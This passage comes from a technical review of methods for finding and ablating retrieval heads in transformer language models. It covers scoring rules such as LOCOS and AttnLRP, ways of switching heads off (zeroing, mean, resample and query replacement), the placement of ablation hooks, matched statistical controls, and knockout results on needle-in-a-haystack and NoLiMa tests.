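In the example, the head's pooled score is 3.8 over 247 answer steps in 200 trials. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers resample the trials with replacement 1,000 times and recompute the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores run from 3.1 to 4.5, and the head's contrast is positive in 188 of the 200 trials. A head with a score of 0.2, a range from −0.1 to 0.5 and a positive contrast in 53% of trials would not count as reliable. Reporting the range and the share of positive trials for each head is good practice with any score, because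 it shows which heads are nearly tied in the ranking.

#### When the answer doesn't match the attended token

Gema and colleagues also computed Wu and colleagues' literal-copy score, and the top head's average fell from 0.97 on literal needles to 0.03 on NoLiMa's non-literal questions. They attribute the drop to the scoring rule, not to a change in how the model retrieves, since a head that attends to the museum gets no credit for producing the name.

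The fall may overstate the difference. Wu and colleagues divide their score by the number of tokens in the needle. If Gema and colleagues did the same, a head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score 1/12, or about 0.08. A score of 0.03 would mean that the head copies the name in about a third of trials. Dividing by the number of answer tokens would allow a fairer comparison.

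LOCOS includes attention scoring as a special case. If a head pushes towards the answer equally strongly from every position it attends to, its LOCOS score is the length-corrected attention on the needle multiplied by a constant. Gema and colleagues say that literal-copying heads meet this condition, but that seems wrong in general, because a head that copies whatever it attends to pushes towards "Yuki" only from positions where "Yuki" appears. Gema and colleagues' assumptions are more plausible when they compare LOCOS with Wu and colleagues' score. The two scores identify the same retrieval heads if a head writes the token it attends to, puts nearly all its attention on one token, and hardly affects the logits of other tokens.

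A negative LOCOS score can mean that a head's support for the answer comes mostly from outside the needle, which is how Gema and colleagues interpret it. A copy-suppression head that attends to the answer in the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score. The two unscaled sums would distinguish these cases.

The formula also uses the answer's raw logit, whereas Olsson and colleagues centre the logits in their copying score. Subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from $u_{y_t}$ would centre the answer's logit.

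### The direct-path objection

LOCOS treats a head's write as if it went straight to the unembedding matrix, and Gema and colleagues discuss what this leaves out. The mildest omission is the final normalisation, which rescales the whole residual stream. It affects all heads about equally at a given step, so it doesn't change their ranking there. But the scale differs between steps, so omitting it gives some steps too much weight in the average.

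Later attention heads can cause larger errors in the score because they read what an earlier head wrote and may amplify or cancel it. A head with a positive score can therefore have a negative effect on the final answer. LOCOS would also give no credit to a head that writes something unrelated to the answer's logit, such as the fact that a place is in Helsinki, even if a later feed-forward layer uses that information to raise the logit.

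Scoring heads this way favours late heads, whose writes pass through few other layers before the output. The top LOCOS heads are mostly in late layers in several of the six models, and scoring by the direct path might be the reason. Olsson and colleagues' translation head is in layer 7 of 40, and this early position may explain its low copying score.

Gema and colleagues respond with a tuned lens, a set of learned corrections with one for each layer. The correction for layer $l$ multiplies the stream by a matrix $A_l$ and adds a constant vector. Training adjusts both so that applying the unembedding matrix to the corrected stream predicts the model's final output as closely as possible. The corrected contribution is

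$$\phi_{t,j}^{\text{lens}} = \alpha_{t,j}\, u_{y_t}^{\top} A_l W_O v_j$$

apart from a constant that cancels when the score compares the needle with the rest of the text.

In Gemma-3-27B, the correction left the high-scoring heads in roughly the same layers, between 35 and 60 of 62. It added only two early heads, both in layer 11. If the direct path had been hiding many early retrieval heads in this model, more of them should have appeared.

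This reply is reasonable but limited. The researchers applied the lens to only one of their six models. The lens is also linear, so it can't recover a write that becomes useful only after a feed-forward layer has transformed it. And because training fits $A_l$ to the whole stream, the matrix captures what the stream at that layer tends to predict, which may differ from what later layers do with one head's write. Activation patching avoids these problems but takes much more compute. It also favoured upper layers on the two models where Gema and colleagues tried it.

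LOCOS also does not score what heads write before the answer steps. A head that moves a fact from the needle to the question while the model reads the question could be essential, but it would get no score. The late heads that LOCOS selects may therefore be the last stage of a longer process. Still, switching them off together damaged NoLiMa answers far more than switching off random heads.

### Tracing relevance back from the answer

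Attribution methods follow a head's influence through all the later layers. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) used such a method to separate in-context heads, which contribute when a model answers from the prompt, from parametric heads, which contribute when it answers from memory. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion).

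AttnLRP starts from the logit of the answer and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides the relevance of a value among the inputs that produced it. In a simple sum, each input's share is proportional to what it added, so if a value of 6 is the sum of 4 and 2, two thirds of its relevance goes to the first input. AttnLRP has special rules for non-linear steps such as normalisation, where ordinary gradients become unreliable. One backward pass gives the relevance of every head, while removing the heads one at a time would take a separate run for each.

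The relevance of head $h$ for an answer $y$ is

$$R_h(y) = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \max\left(R(z_i^h \mid y)_k,\, 0\right)$$

where $z_i^h$ is the head's output at position $i$ before multiplication by the output matrix, and $k$ runs over the numbers in that vector. The sum covers every position in the prompt, so it can include a head that does its work while the model reads the question.

Kahardipraja and colleagues computed this relevance under two conditions. In the open-book condition, the prompt contained a passage with a deliberately false answer, and they traced the relevance of that answer. (In a similar example from the paper, a text describes Mike Tyson as a firefighter, so a model that answers "boxer" is relying on memory.) In the closed-book condition, the prompt had no passage, and they used only questions the model answered correctly. A head's score is its average open-book relevance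 minus its average closed-book relevance.

| Head | Open-book relevance | Closed-book relevance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Head A looks like an in-context head and head B like a parametric head. Head C contributes most in both conditions, but the method places it in neither group. The researchers selected the 100 heads with the highest differences as in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest as parametric heads. Each group makes up about 10% of the heads in Llama and Mistral and about 15% in Gemma.

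This comparison tests more directly than a needle test whether a chat model answered from a document or from memory. It also seems to pick out heads that matter, since switching off 20 in-context heads in Llama did about as much harm as switching off 100 heads chosen by attention.

Some in-context heads process the instruction rather than copy text, and removing the in-context group also hurt answers to questions without a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore divide the group into task heads, which process the instruction, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer. The difference score alone can't distinguish the two types.

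The open-book prompts are also longer. Because the formula sums positive values over all positions, the extra text alone could raise a head's open-book total. A closed-book prompt padded with an irrelevant passage of the same length would be a better comparison.

Discarding negative values can also hide heads that work against the answer. The researchers discard them because this separates the two groups more clearly, but they do so for each number in a head's output before adding the numbers up. If one part of the output has a relevance of +3 and another has −5, the head gets a score of 3, although on balance it works against the answer. A copy-suppression head could therefore be counted as an in-context head. Adding up the positive and negative values first, and keeping the sign of the total, would show which heads these are.

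## How to switch heads off and measure the effect

An ablation tests whether the model does worse without a high-scoring head. Researchers use several kinds, which differ in how much of the head keeps working.

### Zeros, means and borrowed outputs

A head's output on a prompt $x$ is the sum of its average output over some reference set of prompts and a part that is particular to $x$:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

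Zeroing a head's output removes both its mean, $\mu$, and the part that varies with the input, $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$, so it removes only $\delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain how the two methods differ.

Zeroing is the easiest to implement, but it also removes $\mu$, which can itself cause damage. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may rely on that vector as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore call zero an arbitrary value, and they got noisy results when they used it. Zeroing also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training (an off-distribution input), so the model may fail even if the head carried no information about the prompt.

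The result of mean ablation depends on which reference prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that one name occurs twice in a sentence, as "John" does in their example about Mary and John. Every test sentence repeats a name, so averaging over the test sentences would have kept that information. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They took a separate average for each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

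Mean ablation can miss a contribution that is the same on every reference prompt. In the passphrase test, replacing a head's output with its average over other passphrase prompts would remove the head's push towards this particular code but keep its general push towards capital letters and digits. *Thinking Sparks!* tried versions of mean ablation that often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. The study used zeroing instead, and it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

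Replacing outputs with zeros and replacing them with means often have similar effects for sets of components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads chosen for their effect on school mathematics problems cut Llama-3.1-8B's performance on such problems by 40.6%, and using means instead cut it by 36.3%. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops from the two methods. Their sets included whole feed-forward blocks as well as heads, so the two methods may not agree as closely for a single head.

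A third option is to replace the head's output with the constant that damages the model's predictions least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) finds this constant by gradient descent. If even the best constant makes the model noticeably worse, the prompt-specific part of the head's output must matter.

The experimenter can also replace the head's output with its output on another prompt, which is called resample ablation. The new output is realistic, but it carries information from the other prompt. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "K", the first character of the right code, and on the other prompt it adds 3 to the logit of "M". The replacement reduces the lead of "K" over "M" by 6, although the head contributed only 3 to "K". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls this kind of interference spoofing. The experimenter can avoid introducing a rival code by taking the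 output from a prompt that has ordinary text in place of the needle.

### Changing where the head attends

Blocking a head's attention to a passage tests whether the head uses that passage. Researchers usually set the passage's attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights then grow because they must still sum to one. If a head gave the passage a weight of 0.4, the start token 0.5 and everything else 0.1, blocking the passage raises the last two to 0.83 and 0.17. Any change in the answer may come partly from this extra attention. Setting the passage's weights to zero after the softmax removes only the passage's contribution, but the remaining weights then sum to 0.6, which never happens in normal use.

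Neither version removes needle information that an earlier layer has already copied to another token, such as the full stop after the needle. If the answer stays the same, the head may have read the information from that token.

A broader intervention replaces the head's whole attention pattern. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gave the heads of small two- and three-layer models either uniform attention or their average pattern. Both changed the models' behaviour in the same direction. Changing one head at a time had similar effects to changing all of them, but the effects were generally weaker.

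Some studies of retrieval heads replace the head's query. Gema and colleagues computed each head's average query on 50 prompts and inserted it at every position, before the model applied its position encoding. The head can then no longer use the question to direct its attention, but its value and output matrices still work. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform, which means the head writes an average of the values in the prompt.

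The needle's share of that average depends on the prompt's length. With uniform attention, a 12-token needle gets 0.4% of the attention in a 3,000-token prompt but 30% in a 40-token prompt. Query replacement on a short prompt can therefore leave much of the needle's contribution in place.

Attention is guaranteed to be uniform only if the query is zero, because every dot product is then zero. An average query can still match some keys better than others, and an attention sink is a likely match. One appendix of Gema and colleagues' paper describes average queries and another describes zeroed ones, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code to see which were used.

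Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied how models that process images find the relevant picture. They zeroed each head's output because a head with a masked query can still produce output. The zeroing began where the question mentions the object that identifies the picture and stopped at the end of the prompt, so the heads still worked while the model generated its answer. Zeroing a head at every position would also have removed whatever it did while the model processed the earlier text and images. A description of an ablation should therefore include the positions as well as the method.

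### Where to put the hook

Experimenters usually ablate a head with a hook, a function that changes activations while the model runs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how easily a hook can remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix to get another vector of the same length. Each number in this new vector can depend on all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of its numbers removes part of every head's contribution.

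Suppose head A outputs 2 and head B outputs 5. The output matrix writes their sum to the first channel and A minus B to the second, so the block returns (7, −3). Without head A, it should return (5, −5). Zeroing the first channel of the result instead gives (0, −3), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

In GPT-2 the two vectors have the same length, so the faulty code runs without raising an error. Huang found this mistake in an existing implementation and compared the faulty method with the correct one on a copying task. Across the model's 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five usually wouldn't overlap either, so the correlation is the stronger evidence. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001.

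The correct hook zeroes the head's slice of the *input* to the output projection. In PyTorch, this is a forward pre-hook on that projection. Huang's code includes tests that the hook zeroes exactly the requested slice, leaves the other heads' slices unchanged, and has no effect once removed.

The same hook works with grouped-query attention because each query head still has its own slice of the projection's input. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) computes the slices by dividing the actual width of that input by the number of heads. Dividing the width of the residual stream instead can give the wrong slice. In Gemma 2 2B, the stream has 2,304 numbers and each layer has eight heads, so that method would give 288 numbers per head, but each head produces 256.

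### Floors, ceilings and log-probability

Huang's copying prompts contain four common English words, a full stop, and the first three words again, so the correct continuation is the fourth word. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these prompts right. On a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, it got none right.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect on both the addition and copying tasks. Accuracy on the addition task can't fall any further, so it can't show whether an ablation does harm. On the copying task, it falls only if the ablation makes another word more likely than the right one. Ablating a head could lower the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer.

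Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, summed over its tokens. Log-probabilities here are in nats, and a loss of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The unmodified model averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. A head's effect is the drop in this average when the hook removes the head.

If a model already scores near chance on a task, ablation has little accuracy to remove, which is the same problem as with a task the model always fails. Park and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about sets of two to 50 images. With more images, the unmodified models scored closer to the 50% they would get by guessing, so a small drop on the largest sets doesn't show that the heads matter less there.

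### Comparing the drop with matched controls

Huang split the 200 copying prompts into 100 discovery prompts and 100 held-out prompts before measuring any head. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts became the candidates. On the held-out prompts, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. A drop of that size reduces a starting probability of 0.44 to about 0.29.

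This figure is the mean of five separate ablations. Huang did not remove the five heads together, so the result doesn't show how much the model depends on them as a group.

The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.974, so the choice of heads was not due to chance in the discovery sample. But both sets used the same sentence pattern and the same pool of words, which makes a high correlation more likely.

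As controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 sets matched to the candidates by layer. Three of the candidates are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11, so each layer-matched set contains three different heads from the other nine in layer 0 and one non-candidate each from layers 1 and 11. Choosing a replacement for each candidate independently could have picked the same layer 0 head three times.

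| Heads removed, one at a time | Mean drop on held-out prompts (nats) | Middle 90% of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 0.412 | – |
| Random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets of five | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The draws required no extra model runs because each one averaged single-head effects that Huang had already measured. The whole analysis took under four minutes on a desktop or laptop processor.

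If $k$ of $B$ control sets have an effect at least as large as the candidates', the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of the 1,000 sets had as large an effect as the candidates, so $p$ is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the candidate set as one more possible draw, which prevents a p-value of zero. A handful of controls isn't enough. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses five random orderings of the heads, matched for number but not for layer, and five draws can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the effect.

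### Does the damage affect only copying?

Heads that beat both kinds of control may still be needed for every task, not just copying. Huang tested this by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. Removing the candidates worsened addition by about 0.27 nats and copying by 0.139 nats more than that. The random sets had a mean difference of 0.011 nats, but they varied widely, and the p-value was 0.078.

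Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, in which the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The candidates still beat both control groups on copying, but almost no evidence remained that they matter *especially* for copying. DistilGPT2 did pass the test, with a difference of 0.492 nats and a p-value of 0.001.

Addition was a poor choice for this comparison because GPT-2 small can't do it. A fall in the log-probability of an answer the model never gives is weak evidence of damage to a working ability. A task that requires no copying and that the model usually gets right would have been more informative.

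Heads selected for a different task are a stricter control than random heads. Li and Subramani selected components for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. On most tasks, removing the task's own components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random components of the same type. But removing components selected for other tasks reduced it almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another.

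Feed-forward blocks may account for much of this overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were feed-forward blocks, and the other three were attention heads. The result may therefore be weaker for sets that contain only heads. It is still a good reason to test a supposed set of copying heads against a set of the same size selected for another task, such as arithmetic.

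### Five heads that are probably not induction heads

Huang's copying task is a small version of the repeated-token test, so induction heads would be the obvious candidates. Wang and colleagues identified two in GPT-2 small, 5.5 and 6.9, and confirmed both with the repeated-token test. They also call 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads because their attention is less focused. It is not unusual for these heads to be near the middle of the network, since Olsson and colleagues found that most induction heads in their 24- and 40-layer models were in the first half.

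None of these four heads is in Huang's top five, which are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang's three layer-0 heads can't be induction heads of the usual two-layer kind, which need a head in an earlier layer to mark each token with the one before it. Head 1.3 could in principle use a previous-token head in layer 0, but the two strongest that Wang and colleagues found, 2.2 and 4.11, are in later layers than 1.3, so it can't use their output.

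Only one of the five heads, 0.10, appears in Wang and colleagues' account of the model. They list it as a fuzzy duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. In ordinary web text, 0.10 attends strongly to the current token.

A plausible explanation is that the early heads help prepare each token for the rest of the network. Every later layer receives their output, so zeroing them would give all those layers an off-distribution input and disrupt much more than copying. The failed specificity test fits this explanation. Mean ablation would help check it, but Huang didn't run it and doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction.

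The ranking also doesn't show that the known induction heads are unimportant for this task. Several heads may do the same job, and ranking heads by single ablations favours those that have no substitute.

### Why small sets give false nulls

Ablating a single head often has little measurable effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. Other heads can also compensate for those removed. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three regular name mover heads from GPT-2 small reduced the correct name's logit lead by only 5%.

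Accuracy can hide a head's effect even when the rest of the model doesn't compensate for switching it off. In an invented example, ten heads each add 1 to the right answer's logit, and the right answer leads its only rival by 6. Switching off one head reduces the lead to 5, so the right answer still wins and accuracy doesn't change.

| Heads removed | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | Answer correct? |
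|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.953 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.731 | Yes |
| 7 | −1 | 0.269 | No |

If an experimenter looked only at accuracy, removing three heads would suggest that the heads don't matter, and removing seven would suggest that the model depends on them completely.

Bayram's study of position encoding shows a similar pattern in real models. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key vectors. Some pairs rotate quickly as the position increases, and others rotate so slowly that they can still distinguish tokens thousands of positions apart. Bayram zeroed the slowest-rotating eighth of each selected head's dimensions, or 16 of 128 in the two models below. Each head kept its other dimensions and still wrote to the residual stream, so these experiments did not remove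 whole heads.

Bayram varied how many of the detected retrieval heads received this treatment, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

| Model | Heads changed | Share of detected heads | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 30% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 50% | −0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 100% | −0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 31% | −0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 62% | −0.225 |
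| Mistral-7B | 97 | 100% | −0.69 |

An effect of −1 would mean accuracy fell from 100% to zero. With 30 heads switched off, both models seem almost unaffected, and a study that stopped there would have wrongly reported no effect. Because Bayram scored only exact matches from models that started at or near 100%, part of the sudden fall may come from the metric, as in the invented example. The log-probability of the passphrase might have shown an effect at 30 heads.

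Changing too little of each head can also produce a null result. In the top 30 heads of OLMo-2, zeroing the slowest eight dimensions of each head left accuracy at 98.5%. Zeroing 16 lowered it to 88.5%, and zeroing 32 lowered it to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions in the same heads left accuracy at 98%.

Changing more heads of any kind could do more damage, so the sweeps alone don't show that the detector found the right heads. A control makes the same change to an equal number of non-retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-14B, this control left accuracy at 100% when the number of heads changed was half the number detected. In Mistral, it reduced accuracy to zero, while changing the supposed retrieval heads reduced it by only 0.14.

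Bayram attributes the Mistral result to the argmax score, which seems to have missed important heads. With heads chosen by the teacher-forced copy score instead, changing half of them reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while the control stayed at 100%. All these runs used a single random seed.

Removing the same number of heads from each model makes for a poor comparison, because that number is a different share of the heads detected in each. The top 30 were about 36% of the heads detected in OLMo-2 but 30% of those in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the same share from each model is fairer, though the share still depends on the detector and its cut-off. Plotting the effect against the number of heads removed, with a matched control at every point, avoids having to choose a single number.

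### Prompts, heads and layers as samples

A p-value depends on what the experimenter counts as an independent observation. When two ablations use the same prompts, the informative prompts are those that the model gets right under one ablation and wrong under the other. Bayram compared zeroing the slowest and the fastest dimensions in OLMo-2 on 200 prompts. The outcome differed on 23 prompts, and the model failed all 23 only when the slowest dimensions were zeroed. If both outcomes were equally likely, the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction would be 2 × 0.5²³, or about 0.0000002. This is strong evidence about that set of heads on prompts of this kind, but the sample contains only one set of heads.

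Comparing two groups of heads is harder because heads in the same layer are not independent samples. They read the same residual stream, and their properties often depend on the layer's depth. Suppose layers 10 and 20 have ten heads each, and some measure equals 5 for every head in layer 10 and 3 for every head in layer 20. If eight retrieval heads are in layer 10 and two are in layer 20, the retrieval heads average 4.6 and the other heads average 3.4. A test that treats the 20 heads as independent would find a clear difference between the groups, even though the difference comes entirely from the layers.

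To deal with this, Bayram shuffles the labels "retrieval" and "non-retrieval" within each layer 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. In the example, every shuffle gives the same difference of 1.2, so the p-value is 1.

The correction reversed one of Bayram's own results, on whether retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads. In Llama-2-7B, the difference was almost half a standard deviation, and an ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.000007, but shuffling within layers gave 0.43. OLMo-2 had a difference of about the same size, but the p-value after shuffling was 0.0001, so layer depth doesn't explain the difference in that model.

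The same problem affects comparisons of ablation effects, and Huang's layer-matched draws are one way to handle it. In models with grouped-query attention, a stricter control would also match the number of heads taken from each group.

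## What happens when the high-scoring heads are switched off

Switching off the few percent of a model's heads with the highest retrieval scores usually ruins retrieval, while switching off a similar number of random heads has little effect. Nearly every published knockout experiment shows this contrast. The studies disagree about which score is best for identifying the most important heads, and there is less evidence that the damage is limited to retrieval.

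### The first knockouts

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested their retrieval heads on needle prompts they had not used for scoring. They switched off increasing numbers of the highest-scoring heads and did the same with random heads. With 50 retrieval heads off, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50. Switching off random heads lowered the scores much less.

When the heads that scored above about 0.4 were switched off, models began to leave out parts of the needle, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With still more heads off, they invented answers, such as going to the beach, but could still write fluent English. Wu and colleagues suggest that each head holds a piece of the needle, which fits their finding that some heads copy only certain phrases. But the same errors could appear if every head copied every word and added a little to its logit,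 because the words with the smallest lead over their competitors would drop out first.

They also tried more realistic tasks on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In one, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about paragraphs from recent news articles, which Mistral was unlikely to know from training. Switching off retrieval heads reduced F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%, while switching off random heads had no significant effect.

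Wu and colleagues also tested the model on three other benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs). When the model wrote out its reasoning, losing the retrieval heads hurt it badly, and it overlooked facts stated in the question. When it answered directly, neither kind of knockout made much difference. Wu and colleagues presume that direct answers come from knowledge in the weights. That may be right for exam questions, but solving a school mathematics problem requires the numbers in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model probably gets few such problems right without writing out its working, so its accuracy may have had little room to fall.

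### Newer needle tests

Bayram zeroed the outputs of all 87 detected heads in OLMo-2-7B, or 8.5% of the model's heads, and passphrase accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Zeroing 87 random non-retrieval heads left it at 100%. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing the 58 detected heads cut accuracy from 100% to 58%, while zeroing 58 random heads did not change it.

Exact-match scoring makes these contrasts look sharper. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, so this control doesn't account for differences between layers. The 58% that Qwen kept may be due more to the detector than to the model. Bayram's two detectors mostly chose different heads in Qwen, so the knockout could have missed many of the heads that matter.

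Another of Bayram's experiments on Qwen makes the 58% harder to interpret. Zeroing only the 16 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions in the top 30 heads reduced accuracy to 31%. Partial damage to 30 heads therefore did more harm than completely removing 58. Prompt length may explain some of the gap, since the partial test used only 4,096-token prompts while the knockout also used shorter ones. A damaged head also still writes to the residual stream, so it may copy the wrong token if it attends to the wrong place. A removed head writes nothing, which leaves other heads free to supply the answer.

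Zhang and colleagues compared their QRHeads, the heads with the most attention from the question to the relevant passage, with the heads that rank highest on Wu and colleagues' older score. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off the top 32 QRHeads made the model fail a needle test almost completely. Switching off the top 32 heads by the older score hurt performance much less, even though those heads had the advantage of being selected on needle prompts. The QRHeads were selected using 70 questions about long chat histories.

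The comparison depends on how many heads are switched off, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off 16 QRHeads did clearly more damage than switching off the top 16 heads on the older score, but the gap was narrower at 32. Ma and Okazaki counted 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pass the usual cut-off on the older score, so removing 32 may have left enough of them to find the needle. Testing both rankings over the full range of head counts would show whether the older score misses essential heads or only ranks them lower.

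### Questions that share no words with the answer

Gema and colleagues compared two ways of scoring heads on NoLiMa's non-literal questions: LOCOS, which measures how much a head uses the needle to push the model towards the answer, and Wu and colleagues' literal-copy score. They replaced the queries of up to 50 heads and tested each model on 800 held-out trials. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, the length of the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the reference's length. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

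| Ranking used to choose heads in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L with 5 heads off | ROUGE-L with 50 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Literal-copy score, from literal needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Literal-copy score, from NoLiMa prompts | 0.428 | 0.337 |

With random heads off, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402 at every step.

Removing five heads from the last ranking *raised* the score by 0.027 over 800 trials. Gema and colleagues conclude that the literal-copy score identifies heads that don't matter on these questions. The rise could also be partly noise, or the five could include copy-suppression heads, whose removal would make the right answer more likely.

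Switching off the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the scores of five of the six models to nearly zero. Qwen3-32B still scored 0.077, but this doesn't show that the larger model is more robust, because 50 heads are only about 1% of its heads and more than 4% of Qwen3-8B's. The scores also don't distinguish between types of failure, since another name, a refusal and gibberish would all score zero.

#### How much comes from measuring the write

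Unlike the literal-copy score, LOCOS measures what a head writes and doesn't require the attended token to match the output. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by their length-corrected attention to the needle, as an attention-only control.

In Qwen3-8B, switching off the control's top 50 heads left a score of 0.148, about halfway between the 0.292 left by the better literal-copy ranking and the zero left by LOCOS. So roughly half of LOCOS's advantage on this model seems to come from dropping the token match and half from measuring the write.

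The benefit of measuring the write varied between models. LOCOS clearly beat the control on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, where switching off 50 heads left a score of 0.077 with LOCOS and 0.346 with the control. The two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The control did better on Gemma-3-27B, where switching off 20 heads left a score of 0.118 with the control and 0.369 with LOCOS. The control was still ahead at 50 heads.

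Gema and colleagues checked whether LOCOS did worse there because it ignores later layers. Their tuned-lens correction closed much of the gap when many heads were switched off, but switching off only the first few heads on the list then did less damage than before. They conclude that attention to the needle is the better guide in this model. It makes sense to run both rankings on a new model, since the control needs no extra data.

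These results apply to the heads as a set. When Gema and colleagues scored heads individually by activation patching, their top ten shared two heads with LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The expected overlap by chance in Qwen3-8B is about 0.1 heads, so the lists are related, but switching off 50 heads together is not evidence that any particular one is essential.

### The circularity objection

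LOCOS selects heads for raising the answer's logit. If a head adds 3 to the logit of "Yuki", removing it lowers that logit by 3, whether or not the head retrieved the name from the prompt. A fall in accuracy might therefore be a result of the selection rule rather than evidence of retrieval.

In a bottom-*k* test, Gema and colleagues switched off the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as heads that contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near the baseline and followed the random control at every step. If any large contribution to the answer's logit mattered equally, removing these heads should have hurt performance as much as removing the top-scoring ones.

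This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the two groups aren't fairly matched. Copy-suppression heads can also get negative scores, and removing them improves the answer, which could offset the harm from removing the others. It is also unclear whether the two groups affect the output equally strongly. Gema and colleagues say they do, but they also report that a few heads have large positive scores while most cluster near zero, with a much shorter tail on the negative side.

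The intervention also favours the reply. Replacing a head's query spreads its attention over the whole prompt, nearly all of which lies outside the needle. A head that promotes the answer from many places in the surrounding text may therefore keep much of its effect, while a head that depends on the needle loses nearly all of its effect. A stricter control would pick heads that push towards the answer as strongly in total as the top group, but from text outside the needle, and zero the outputs of both groups.

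Tasks that were not used to select the heads provide better evidence. If the top heads only boosted whatever answer the model was about to give, switching them off should also make the model worse at answering from memory.

### Memory, arithmetic and longer documents

To test this, Gema and colleagues asked about the countries that cities belong to, 100 popular facts (such as who the mother of Jesus is) and simple sums such as 47 + 23. They combine the results in a dissociation score:

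$$\text{DS}(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the ROUGE-L score on NoLiMa, $P$ is the average accuracy on the three other tests, and the subscript 0 marks the unmodified model. Suppose switching off 30 heads lowers $R$ from 0.40 to 0.10 and $P$ from 0.80 to 0.76. $R$ has fallen by 75% and $P$ by 5%, so the score is 0.70. A score of 1 would mean that $R$ had fallen to zero and $P$ had not changed.

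LOCOS reached the highest peak in all six models, and accuracy on the other tests stayed near the baseline. This is good evidence that its heads don't boost every answer, but weaker evidence that they are used only for retrieval. The questions are very easy, so a model can become much less confident in an answer, such as the name of Jesus's mother, and still get it right.

The intervention is also milder for the short questions, because uniform attention over a dozen or so tokens still gives each number or name a noticeable weight. The comparison would be fairer if the same questions came after several thousand tokens of irrelevant text.

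The dissociation score can hide differences too. If switching off a set of heads removes 90% of retrieval performance and 20% of performance on everything else, that set also gets 0.70. Reporting the two losses separately avoids this.

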